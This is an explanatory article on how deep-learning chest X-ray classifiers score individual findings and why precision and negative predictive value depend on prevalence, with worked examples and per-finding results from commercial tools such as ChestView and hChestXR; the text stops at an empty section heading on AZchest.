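# Reliability of deep-learning chest X-ray classifiers for individual findings

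## What does a chest X-ray classifier output, and how is each finding scored?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a separate score for each abnormality on a fixed list. Radiologists call these abnormalities findings, and examples include air around the lung and an enlarged heart. Almost all current classifiers use deep learning, in which a neural network (a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable weights) learns from labeled radiographs. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that one commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, was trained on 262,445 labeled radiographs.

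Much of the demand for chest X-ray classifiers comes from a shortage of radiologists. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) write in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* that chest radiography is the most common medical imaging study in the world, and that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes how a shortage of radiologists delays reports at many UK centres. Software could take over some of the reading if its results were reliable, but reliability varies a great deal between findings. A classifier can be right about nearly every radiograph without a pneumothorax and still be wrong in half or more of its pneumothorax alarms, because the first rate is a share of the radiographs without a pneumothorax and the second is a share of the alarms.

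### The radiograph and seven findings

A technician makes a frontal chest radiograph by sending X-rays through the chest onto a flat detector. Air lets most of them through, so healthy lung looks dark, while bone, fluid and the heart absorb more and look white. For patients who can stand, the beam usually enters from the back (posteroanterior, PA). For patients who cannot leave their beds, staff use a portable machine and send the beam in from the front (anteroposterior, AP). An image from the side, the lateral view, often accompanies a PA film. A frontal image flattens a three-dimensional chest, so some areas are hard to see. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which radiologists disagreed on 1–3% of films from an everyday mix of normal and abnormal cases.

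*Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024), a consensus vocabulary from thirteen specialists, defines pneumothorax as air or gas in the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall. The lung can collapse, so missing a pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a false alarm can lead to a needless CT scan or, at worst, a needless chest drain. Pleural effusion is too much fluid in the same gap. Missing it can leave heart failure, infection or cancer uninvestigated, while a false alarm usually leads to an ultrasound scan. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, conventionally defined on a PA film as a heart shadow wider than half the chest. Missing it can delay the diagnosis of heart disease, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary echocardiogram.

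The other four findings are in the lung itself. Atelectasis is partial or complete collapse of lung tissue. It is often a harmless strip near the diaphragm, but it is sometimes caused by a tumour blocking an airway, so a miss can hide a cancer. Constant overcalling teaches readers to ignore the finding. Consolidation is lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. The usual concern is pneumonia, so a miss delays antibiotics and an overcall leads to unnecessary ones. Pulmonary edema is fluid that has seeped from the blood vessels into the lung, most often because the heart is failing. A miss leaves a breathless patient untreated, and an overcall may put someone on diuretics unnecessarily. A nodule is a roughly round spot up to 30 mm across; anything larger is called a mass. Some nodules are early lung cancers, and Topff and colleagues note that missed lung cancer is among the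 most frequent reasons for malpractice actions against radiologists. A false nodule leads to CT scans and weeks of anxiety.

*Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Srivastava, Gupta and Nath, 2025) points out that missing a critical finding often does more harm than a false alarm. This is a fair reason to tolerate some false alarms, but it does not determine how many. Chest X-rays are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

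The findings also tend to occur together. A large effusion compresses the lung beside it, causing atelectasis, and cardiomegaly often comes with edema. A classifier therefore has to be able to report several findings at once.

### From one image to a list of yes and no

The software first shrinks the radiograph to a fixed grid of pixels, 380 by 380 in the system that Srivastava and colleagues built. A shared network then condenses the grid into one row of numbers that describes the image. In *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), which covers 14 labels, each of the five networks it combines produces a row of 512 numbers. Every finding draws on the same row. Only the last set of weights differs from finding to finding, and it turns the row into a single raw score, z, which rises with the evidence for that finding. A sigmoid function squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

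score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the last step, each finding is marked "present" if its score is above a threshold and "absent" otherwise. Suppose a radiograph has raw scores of 2.0 for pleural effusion, 1.5 for cardiomegaly and −3.0 for pneumothorax. The sigmoid function converts these to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.05. With thresholds of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, the classifier marks effusion and cardiomegaly as present and pneumothorax as absent. Developers usually set a separate threshold for each finding, and a different choice can change the results without any change to the network. A score of 0.88 means an 88% chance of effusion only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 88 of every 100 radiographs with that score show effusion.

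Multi-label chest X-ray classifiers vary in how many findings they score. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) describes a model with 30 sigmoid outputs, while the Lunit product covers ten findings and displays each score on a scale from 0 to 100. Siemens's AI-Rad Companion covers five findings and grades each from 1 to 10. Its manufacturer has preset it to show only findings that score at least 6, according to *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*. With this setting, a radiologist cannot tell whether a finding that isn't shown scored 1 or 5.

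A classifier that must pick a single class typically uses a softmax function for the final step instead of sigmoids. Softmax divides e^z for each class by the sum over all classes, so the scores add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others. Applied to the same three raw scores, softmax gives effusion 0.62, cardiomegaly 0.38 and pneumothorax 0.004. The program reports only effusion and omits the enlarged heart. Suppose a doctor then drains the fluid and the raw score for effusion falls to −2.0. The cardiomegaly score rises from 0.38 to 0.96 although the heart has not changed, whereas with sigmoids it stays at 0.82.

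About 52% of the frontal images in the *PulmoSight-XAI* dataset have more than one positive label, so making findings compete for probability fails on chest films, although it works for sorting photographs into cats and dogs. Separate sigmoids avoid this competition, but the findings are still not wholly independent because their scores are all computed from the same features. Srivastava and colleagues also add a small correction to each raw score, based on the probabilities of the other findings, so that strong evidence for cardiomegaly slightly raises the score for edema.

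### Counting right and wrong answers

An evaluator scores a classifier by comparing its yes/no outputs with a reference standard, which is treated as the truth. The standard may be a panel of expert readers, a CT scan or labels from the original radiology reports, and the results are only as reliable as that standard. For a given finding, each radiograph falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. A radiograph with the finding is a true positive if the classifier flags it and a false negative if it doesn't. A radiograph without the finding is a false positive if the classifier flags it and a true negative if it doesn't.

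Here is an invented test of pleural effusion on 1,000 radiographs, 200 of which truly show one:

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool flags effusion | 170 true positives (TP) | 80 false positives (FP) | 250 |
| Tool does not flag | 30 false negatives (FN) | 720 true negatives (TN) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five ratios come out of this table:

- Sensitivity, or recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 170 / 200 = 85%
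- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 720 / 800 = 90%
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP) = 170 / 250 = 68%
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN) = 720 / 750 = 96%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all radiographs = 890 / 1,000 = 89%

Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of patients with and without a finding, respectively, whom the tool classifies correctly, so their denominators are the column totals. Precision and NPV are the shares of the tool's positive and negative results that are correct, so their denominators are the row totals. A doctor looking at a flagged film knows the tool's result but not whether the finding is present, so the useful measure is precision.

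A specificity of 90% means that the tool flags one in ten of the radiographs without an effusion, 80 out of 800. Readers can easily mistake this rate for the share of alarms that are false, which is 80 out of 250, or nearly one in three. The gap between the two figures depends on how many of the 1,000 patients had an effusion, and it widens as a finding becomes rarer.

Accuracy is less informative than the other four measures. A program that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on this test, because 800 of the 1,000 radiographs show no effusion, but it would miss the effusion in each of the other 200.

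All these figures apply to a single threshold. Lowering it moves some radiographs from the "does not flag" row to the "flags" row, both true cases and false alarms, so sensitivity tends to rise and specificity to fall. The sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold are called the operating point. The figures also apply to a single finding, so a classifier with 14 outputs has 14 such tables for the same 1,000 films. Published results often average across findings. *PulmoSight-XAI*, for instance, lists accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1 (a blend of precision and sensitivity) as averages in which every label counts equally. That list does not include precision or NPV separately, so readers have to work out how far to trust an alarm.

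### How uneven the findings are

The effusion example used a prevalence of 20%, meaning that 20% of the radiographs in the group truly show the finding. In a large hospital dataset, that is realistic for effusion but far too high for most of the urgent findings. Much of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset that Johnson and colleagues assembled from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It contains 377,110 images in 227,835 studies, where a study is all the images that share one radiology report. Tran, Ngo and colleagues (2026) counted the labels in 211,130 of those studies for *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space*.

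| Label | Positive studies | Share of all studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| No finding | 69,204 | 32.8% |
| Support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers) | 63,135 | 29.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 56,679 | 26.8% |
| Atelectasis | 52,818 | 25.0% |
| Lung opacity | 51,684 | 24.5% |
| Cardiomegaly | 47,579 | 22.5% |
| Edema | 37,934 | 18.0% |
| Pneumonia | 32,292 | 15.3% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 15,497 | 7.3% |
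| Consolidation | 14,190 | 6.7% |
| Pneumothorax | 10,791 | 5.1% |
| Lung lesion | 6,801 | 3.2% |
| Fracture | 4,590 | 2.2% |
| Pleural other | 2,519 | 1.2% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because a study has 2.2 positive labels on average. They also depend on the labelling rule, because Tran and colleagues counted a finding as positive if the report mentioned it as uncertain and as negative if the report didn't mention it.

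Class imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of positive and negative examples of a finding. Pleural effusion has fewer than three negative studies for each positive one, pneumothorax has nearly 19, and "pleural other", a catch-all for pleural abnormalities outside the main categories, has about 83. A program that never flags anything would therefore reach 94.9% accuracy on pneumothorax and 98.8% on "pleural other". The training data contain more than 20 examples of effusion for every example of "pleural other".

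None of these percentages carries over to another site. Even two large American hospital datasets differ widely. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* gives training-set counts in which cardiomegaly appears on 19.7% of frontal images from MIMIC-CXR and 12.3% of those from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. The "no finding" label covers 33.3% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 8.9% of the CheXpert images. Differences in labelling and in the patients may each explain part of this.

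MIMIC-CXR skews towards sick patients. Every patient in it had at least one chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and the dataset also includes their other chest radiographs from those years. About a third of the images come from portable machines. Clinics and screening vans serve different populations. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* reports that AI software classed 67% of 9,585 radiographs from community screening in Nigeria as normal. That is about double the "no finding" share in MIMIC-CXR, but the comparison is rough because the Nigerian figure comes from software reading images and the MIMIC-CXR figure comes from radiologists' reports.

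Topff and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they ran the same report-reading software at two Dutch hospitals and excluded bedside radiographs at both. Reports mentioned a pneumothorax for 93 of 19,637 radiographs (0.5%) at a general hospital in Tilburg and 297 of 5,467 (5.4%) at a cancer centre in Amsterdam. For a pneumothorax detector with one fixed threshold, a far larger share of alarms would therefore be false in Tilburg, even if sensitivity and specificity were the same at both hospitals.

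## Why does precision fall for rare findings while specificity stays high?

As pneumothorax becomes rarer, a detector has fewer radiographs on which it can raise a true alarm and slightly more on which it can raise a false one. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, therefore falls. Specificity stays the same because it is the share of radiographs without a pneumothorax that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, and that share doesn't depend on how many such radiographs there are.

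### Turning the probability around

Bayes' theorem converts sensitivity, the chance of an alarm given the finding, into precision, the chance of the finding given an alarm. Let p be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, all written as fractions. A share p of the radiographs shows the finding, and the tool flags a share Se of those, so true positives make up Se × p of all radiographs. The remaining 1 − p don't show the finding, and the tool wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them, so false positives make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Precision is the true positives divided by all the positives:

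Precision = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The same steps for the negative results give:

NPV = Sp × (1 − p) / [Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p]

In the invented effusion test, sensitivity was 85%, specificity 90% and prevalence 20%. The precision formula gives 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.08) = 68%, which matches the count in the table. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a guide to the pitfalls of evaluation scores, gives the formulas for precision and NPV and notes that both depend on the study population as well as on the classifier. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a single value for either that applies to every hospital.

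Odds make the role of prevalence easier to see. The odds of a finding are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a prevalence of 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives the odds that an alarm is right:

Odds after an alarm = p / (1 − p) × Se / (1 − Sp)

The factor p / (1 − p) is the prior odds, which depend on the patients. The factor Se / (1 − Sp) is the positive likelihood ratio. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines it as the chance of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the chance in someone without it. Precision is the product of these two factors divided by one plus that product.

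### One tool at three prevalences

A tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% has a positive likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so each positive result multiplies the odds that the finding is present by 45. The table shows how such a tool would perform on 10,000 radiographs.

| Prevalence | Radiographs with the finding | True positives | False positives | Prior odds | Odds after an alarm | Precision |
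|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 1 to 4 | 11.25 | 92% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 196 | 1 to 49 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 199 | 1 to 199 | 0.23 | 18% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, false positives rise by only about a quarter, from 160 to 199, while true positives fall from 1,800 to 45. Precision falls almost entirely because there are fewer true cases. Half the alarms are right when the prior odds are 1 to 45, a prevalence of about 2.2%. At much lower prevalences, halving the prevalence roughly halves the precision.

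Topff and colleagues compared two Dutch hospitals that fall on either side of that point. Reports mentioned a pneumothorax for 5.4% of radiographs at the Amsterdam cancer centre and 0.5% in Tilburg. If this tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, about 72% of its pneumothorax alarms would be correct in Amsterdam, compared with about 18% in Tilburg.

Prevalence is a sensible starting estimate when nothing else is known about the patient, but a doctor usually knows more. If sudden chest pain and missing breath sounds on one side put the chance of pneumothorax at 30%, a positive result from this tool raises it to 95%. The same result on a routine film before surgery may well be false.

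Prevalence is often much higher in test sets than in clinics. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, report that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, mainly because a realistic one would require very large samples. Their example is an approved tool with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95% for incidental pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries that turns up on a scan done for another reason. About 5% of the tool's alarms would be false at a prevalence of 50%, compared with 63% at a prevalence of 3%, which they treat as a plausible real-world figure.

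An enriched sample, a test set with added positive cases, can produce a similar contrast. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* describes a model for detecting abnormal bone in a ligament of the thoracic spine on chest X-rays. The study matched positive and negative cases one to one. At an assumed prevalence of 1%, the model would be expected to produce about 89 true alerts and 198 false ones per 10,000 radiographs, a precision of 31%. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98%.

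### How specific would a tool have to be?

Rearranging the precision formula gives the false-positive rate that a tool can afford. For a target precision q:

1 − Sp = Se × p × (1 − q) / [q × (1 − p)]

When the target precision is 50%, the two terms in q cancel and the right-hand side becomes Se × p / (1 − p). At a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 0.5%, this equals 0.0045, so the tool needs a specificity of about 99.55%. It needs 98.2% at a prevalence of 2%, and 77.5% at 20%. To reach a precision of 90% at a prevalence of 0.5%, it would need a specificity of 99.95%, which allows five false alarms among 9,950 radiographs without the finding.

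A small rise in specificity, from 98% to 99.55%, cuts false alarms from 199 to 45. Better sensitivity improves precision much less. If the tool found all 50 cases and specificity stayed at 98%, precision would rise only from 18% to 20%. Rounding also matters, because a specificity reported as 98% could be anything from 97.5% to 98.5%, which at a prevalence of 0.5% corresponds to a precision of 15% to 23%.

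Searches of health records for rare diseases are a more extreme case. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* reports specificities above 99.995% for most of the algorithms it covers, but the best precision after adjustment for prevalence was 10.67%, for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder. These diseases are far rarer than any common chest finding. About eight false positives for each true case may be acceptable if each only requires a review of the patient's notes, but would be harder to justify if each led to a CT scan.

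### What a high NPV is worth

NPV rises as a finding becomes rarer, because most radiographs then lack it, so most negative results would be right whatever the tool did. The baseline is again the program that answers "absent" for every radiograph. Its NPV, like its accuracy, equals the share of radiographs without the finding. The next table gives the figures for the tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on 10,000 radiographs.

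| Prevalence | Missed cases | True negatives | NPV of the tool | Accuracy of the tool | NPV and accuracy of always "absent" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 200 | 7,840 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 80% |
| 2% | 20 | 9,604 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9,751 | 99.95% | 98.0% | 99.5% |

The tool misses one case in ten in every row, even though an NPV of 99.95% sounds much safer than one of 97.5%. NPV rises only because fewer patients have the finding. A negative result raises the probability that a patient doesn't have the finding by 17.5 percentage points when prevalence is 20%, but by less than half a point when it is 0.5%.

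That comparison can make a good tool look useless, so it helps to work in odds here too. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − Se) / Sp, here 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.10, so a negative result cuts the odds of the finding roughly tenfold at any prevalence. At 0.5% prevalence, the chance of a pneumothorax falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000. The NPV alone doesn't show how much of that low final risk is due to the test and how much to the patient's risk already being small.

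Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. At prevalences of 2% and 0.5%, the tool is less accurate than the program that always answers "absent". The two give different answers only on radiographs the tool flags, where the tool is right about the true positives and the program is right about the false positives. The tool is therefore more accurate only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning its precision is above 50%. Few hospitals would give up a tool that finds 45 of 50 pneumothoraces because its accuracy is lower. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed pneumothorax and a needless second look, so it is a poor guide to whether a tool is useful.

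Reports need to give sensitivity alongside NPV because NPV barely changes when a tool gets worse at finding a rare abnormality. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* gives figures for pneumothorax at a prevalence of 2.0%. As the cut-off on the tool's 1-to-10 scale rises from 6 to 10, sensitivity falls from 70% to 30%, but the rounded NPV is 99% at every setting. The NPV alone would not show that the tool misses 70% of pneumothoraces at a cut-off of 10.

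The same problem occurs outside chest X-rays. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI for brain haemorrhage, reports precision of 50–61% in unselected emergency patients and an NPV above 94% in every prevalence scenario. It cites an NPV above 98% in typical emergency departments as support for giving AI-negative scans lower priority. That may be reasonable for deciding which scan to read next, but the justification depends on the share of bleeds the tool finds, because an NPV of 98% could come mostly from the rarity of bleeding.

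### Four pneumothoraces in Alicante

A study from a hospital emergency department in Alicante, Spain, shows all of this in a small sample. In *Fiabilidad y validez de un sistema asistido por inteligencia artificial*, Silva Afonso, Gallardo-Rodríguez and colleagues tested ChestView, a commercial tool from Gleamer, on 346 randomly selected chest radiographs from 2024. A trainee and an expert radiologist read each one, and another radiologist resolved disagreements using the patient's records and any other scans. Four radiographs showed a pneumothorax and 58 showed a pleural effusion.

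| | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| True positives | 3 | 31 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 27 |
| False positives | 4 | 5 |
| True negatives | 338 | 283 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 53% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Precision | 43% | 86% |
| NPV | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| NPV of always "absent" | 98.8% | 83.2% |

ChestView found a larger share of pneumothoraces than of effusions and had slightly higher specificity for pneumothorax, but its precision for pneumothorax was only half as high. This was because it raised almost the same number of false alarms for each finding, while there were far fewer pneumothoraces to find.

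Only four of the 346 radiographs showed a pneumothorax, so the counts support ChestView's negative results less strongly than Silva Afonso and colleagues suggest when they call the NPV extraordinarily high and a negative result extremely reliable. Always answering "absent" would have had an NPV of 98.8% and been right on 342 radiographs, one more than ChestView. If ChestView had missed all four pneumothoraces and raised the same four false alarms, its NPV would still have been 98.8%. Emergency doctors caught two of the four in their routine reports, with an NPV of 99.4%.

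With only four cases, the sensitivity estimate is very imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99% for the sensitivity (three out of four) and 10% to 82% for the precision (three out of seven). Silva Afonso and colleagues acknowledge that the low number of positives makes sensitivity unreliable, but they still place the tool's clinical value in its high NPV. The small numbers weaken that argument too, because whether a negative result adds anything depends on the sensitivity. The department took about 44,350 chest radiographs for suspected heart, lung or chest disease in 2023. At that volume, one miss per 346 would mean about 128 missed pneumothoraces a year, although an estimate based on a single miss could be far off.

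In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review that includes the Alicante study, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the high NPV. They attribute it largely to the rarity of pneumothorax in the sample and warn against applying it to patients at higher risk, such as those with major trauma. If 20% of patients had a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98.8% would give an NPV of 94%, so about one in 17 patients with a negative result would have a pneumothorax.

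### Do sensitivity and specificity really stay fixed?

Every calculation above changes the prevalence but holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is the usual textbook assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, although it notes that study design and population can shift them. Klontzas and colleagues call them independent of prevalence. That is correct as arithmetic. If a researcher adds 1,000 normal radiographs from the same pool to a test set, specificity will not change except by chance.

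However, hospitals differ in more than the number of normal radiographs. A hospital with more pneumothoraces may also have larger ones, and its patients without a pneumothorax may have other lung disease that looks like one. Usher-Smith and colleagues call differences in a test's performance between groups of patients the "spectrum effect". They explain that it occurs because most diseases lie on a continuum and every test makes errors. Patients close to the dividing line between healthy and ill are the easiest to misclassify, so a test's error rates depend on how many such patients there are.

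The simulation defines disease as a value above a fixed threshold for some underlying quantity, such as true blood glucose. The test measures that quantity with some error. Lowering the population average makes disease rarer and leaves the remaining cases clustered just above the threshold, so sensitivity falls. Most healthy people then lie well below the threshold, so specificity rises. Across the simulated prevalences, sensitivity and specificity vary by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios change tenfold.

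Precision depends not only on prevalence but also on a test's sensitivity and specificity, which can vary between populations. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulate a population with two well-separated clusters, one healthy and one ill. At a prevalence of 20%, the test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99% in that population, compared with 85% and 95% in the original one. The positive likelihood ratios are 98 and 17, respectively. They also cite a real exercise test for coronary artery disease, whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

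The largest body of evidence comes from *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of systematic reviews and left out studies that had recruited cases and controls separately. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups by prevalence. The odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds that it would correctly clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). On both measures, the two middle groups lay in order between these extremes.

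An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, which Usher-Smith and colleagues summarise, found a significant association with prevalence in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Murad and colleagues suggest this may be due to the analysis's smaller size.

The average pattern in Murad's analysis would make precision fall somewhat less. Suppose the tool's 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity came from a high-prevalence study, and both changed by the ratios in that analysis when the tool moved to a low-prevalence hospital. Sensitivity would drop to about 86% and specificity would rise to about 99.05%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the tool would raise about 43 true alarms and 95 false ones per 10,000 radiographs, for a precision of 31% instead of 18%. It would also miss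 seven pneumothoraces instead of five.

This is only an illustration. Murad and colleagues pooled studies of all kinds of tests, from blood tests to physical examination, and about a fifth of the studies were of imaging. They found an association but did not establish its cause. Differences in the threshold between studies or errors in the reference standard could explain part of it.

False-positive labels in the reference standard lower a tool's apparent sensitivity more when the finding is rare. Suppose the standard wrongly labels 1% of normal radiographs as pneumothorax, and the tool's errors are independent of these labelling errors. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 10,000 radiographs would include 50 real cases and about 100 false labels, so a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 31%. At a prevalence of 20%, the same rate of labelling error would reduce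 the apparent sensitivity only to about 87%.

Sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence for every test. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay* pools studies of a laboratory test for a bowel infection. Sensitivity was 99% and specificity 96% in studies where fewer than 15% of samples were positive, compared with 97% and 95% where the share was higher. One plausible reason is that a laboratory test for a particular microbe has fewer borderline cases than a search for faint shadows on a radiograph. However, results varied widely between the studies, so the comparison could easily have missed small differences.

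Study design can also make precision worse than the formula predicts. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. At a prevalence of 10%, 78% of its positive results would be right. In a sample from the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, and only 50% of positive results are right. Putting the local prevalence into Bayes' formula adjusts for how many patients are sick, but not for a study's exclusion of patients who are hard to diagnose.

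Murad and colleagues advise clinicians to compare the prevalence in their own setting with that in the published study, because a large difference suggests that the patients differ in other ways too. Pneumothorax was less than a tenth as common in Tilburg as at the Amsterdam cancer centre, so by this advice the sensitivity and specificity measured in Amsterdam would be a doubtful basis for predicting precision in Tilburg.

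## How do current tools perform on common and rare findings?

Three studies from 2026 report how commercial tools performed on each finding. Two of them tested hChestXR against CT scans. Its precision for pneumothorax was 48% in one and 97% in the other. The third, a larger international study, tested AZchest. hChestXR has no output for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), so the evidence on that finding comes from AZchest and from ChestEye, a tool that a Brazilian group tested in 2025.

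### hChestXR at four hospitals

HeviAI, a company in Istanbul, trained hChestXR on more than 300,000 frontal chest radiographs. The software gives a yes or no for each of seven findings and draws a box around whatever it flags. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested it at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50 on the radiographs of 940 adults at teaching hospitals in Istanbul, Izmir, Ankara and Sofia.

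Every patient had also received a chest CT as part of their care. The CT had to be taken within two days of the radiograph for findings that can change quickly, such as pneumothorax and effusion, and within 14 days for the others. A chest radiologist and a trainee at each hospital used the CT to decide whether a finding was present, then judged whether it was reasonably visible on the radiograph. Only findings that passed both steps counted as positive, so a nodule under 6 mm counted as absent. A detection by hChestXR counted as a true positive only if its box was also in the right place.

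| Finding | Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | NPV | False positives per 100 examinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 21.0% | 166 | 99 | 31 | 84% | 87% | 63% | 95% | 10.5 |
| Consolidation | 18.3% | 133 | 141 | 39 | 77% | 82% | 49% | 94% | 15.0 |
| Atelectasis | 15.2% | 92 | 73 | 51 | 64% | 91% | 56% | 93% | 7.8 |
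| Nodule or mass | 9.7% | 70 | 91 | 21 | 77% | 89% | 43% | 97% | 9.7 |
| Pulmonary edema | 4.5% | 31 | 41 | 11 | 74% | 95% | 43% | 99% | 4.4 |
| Fracture | 3.4% | 29 | 21 | 3 | 91% | 98% | 58% | 100% | 2.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.2% | 19 | 21 | 2 | 90% | 98% | 48% | 100% | 2.2 |

Specificity was much lower for consolidation than for pneumothorax, but about half the alarms were correct for both because consolidation was eight times as common. In 100 examinations, a radiologist would still see about 15 false alarms for consolidation and two for pneumothorax, so precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is a poor measure on its own of how much extra work a tool creates.

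hChestXR raised 21 false alarms each for fracture and pneumothorax. Precision was higher for fracture only because there were 29 true alarms, compared with 19 for pneumothorax. With so few cases, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for pneumothorax precision runs from 33% to 63%. Across all seven findings, the software raised 540 true alarms and 487 false ones. That is about 52 false alarms per 100 examinations, though some radiographs had more than one.

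Precision is likely to be lower than this at a hospital that takes radiographs of everyone. Doctors had ordered a CT for all 940 patients in the study, and nearly half had at least one of the seven findings. At a pneumothorax prevalence of 0.5%, close to the rate in Tilburg, the same error rates would give a precision of about 17%. Basar and colleagues warn against applying the precision and NPV to routine patients, and add that the high NPVs don't show that the software can rule out disease by itself.

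### The spread between the four hospitals

The pooled figures hide large differences. This table gives the lowest and highest value at any of the four hospitals.

| Finding | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 4.3–32.9% | 69–91% | 81–95% | 14–89% |
| Consolidation | 4.7–27.8% | 43–86% | 73–92% | 7–72% |
| Atelectasis | 1.7–27.6% | 56–68% | 81–100% | 5–100% |
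| Nodule or mass | 4.0–18.8% | 58–83% | 83–94% | 13–69% |
| Pulmonary edema | 0–8.3% | 67–100% | 90–97% | 0–69% |
| Fracture | 0.3–7.6% | 85–100% | 97–99% | 10–86% |
| Pneumothorax | 0–6.8% | 88–100% | 96–100% | 0–100% |

Some of these extremes mean very little because they rest on so few cases. Of the 21 pneumothoraces, 17 were in Izmir, three in Sofia, one in Ankara and none in Istanbul. The 0% precision comes from Istanbul, where any pneumothorax alarm had to be false. Basar and colleagues describe the comparison between hospitals as exploratory and say that the counts, especially for pneumothorax, fracture and edema, are too small for firm conclusions about any one site.

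The same caution applies to the significance tests. The reported p-value for the difference in pneumothorax sensitivity is below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. But hChestXR missed only two pneumothoraces, both in Izmir, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 1.

The consolidation results are more informative because there were 172 cases. The 7% precision must be Istanbul's, because at any other hospital it would require more false alarms than the software raised in the whole study. Istanbul had 14 cases, and the published ranges imply that hChestXR found six of them and raised about 76 false alarms. Low prevalence explains part of the low precision, since the pooled error rates would give a precision of about 17% at Istanbul's prevalence of 4.7%. The rest of the drop came from Istanbul's sensitivity of 43% and specificity of about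 73%, both the lowest of the four hospitals.

By the same reasoning, precision for effusion and atelectasis was also lowest in Istanbul. The hospital there supplied about a third of the patients but more than half of the false alarms for each of the three findings. Its specificity was lower than elsewhere even though disease was rarer, the opposite of the average pattern that Murad and colleagues found across thousands of studies of diagnostic tests. A hospital with healthier patients therefore can't assume that specificity will be better. Basar and colleagues list differences in patients, equipment, image processing and projection as possible causes, but their data can't separate the effects of each.

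### AZchest on 10,456 radiographs

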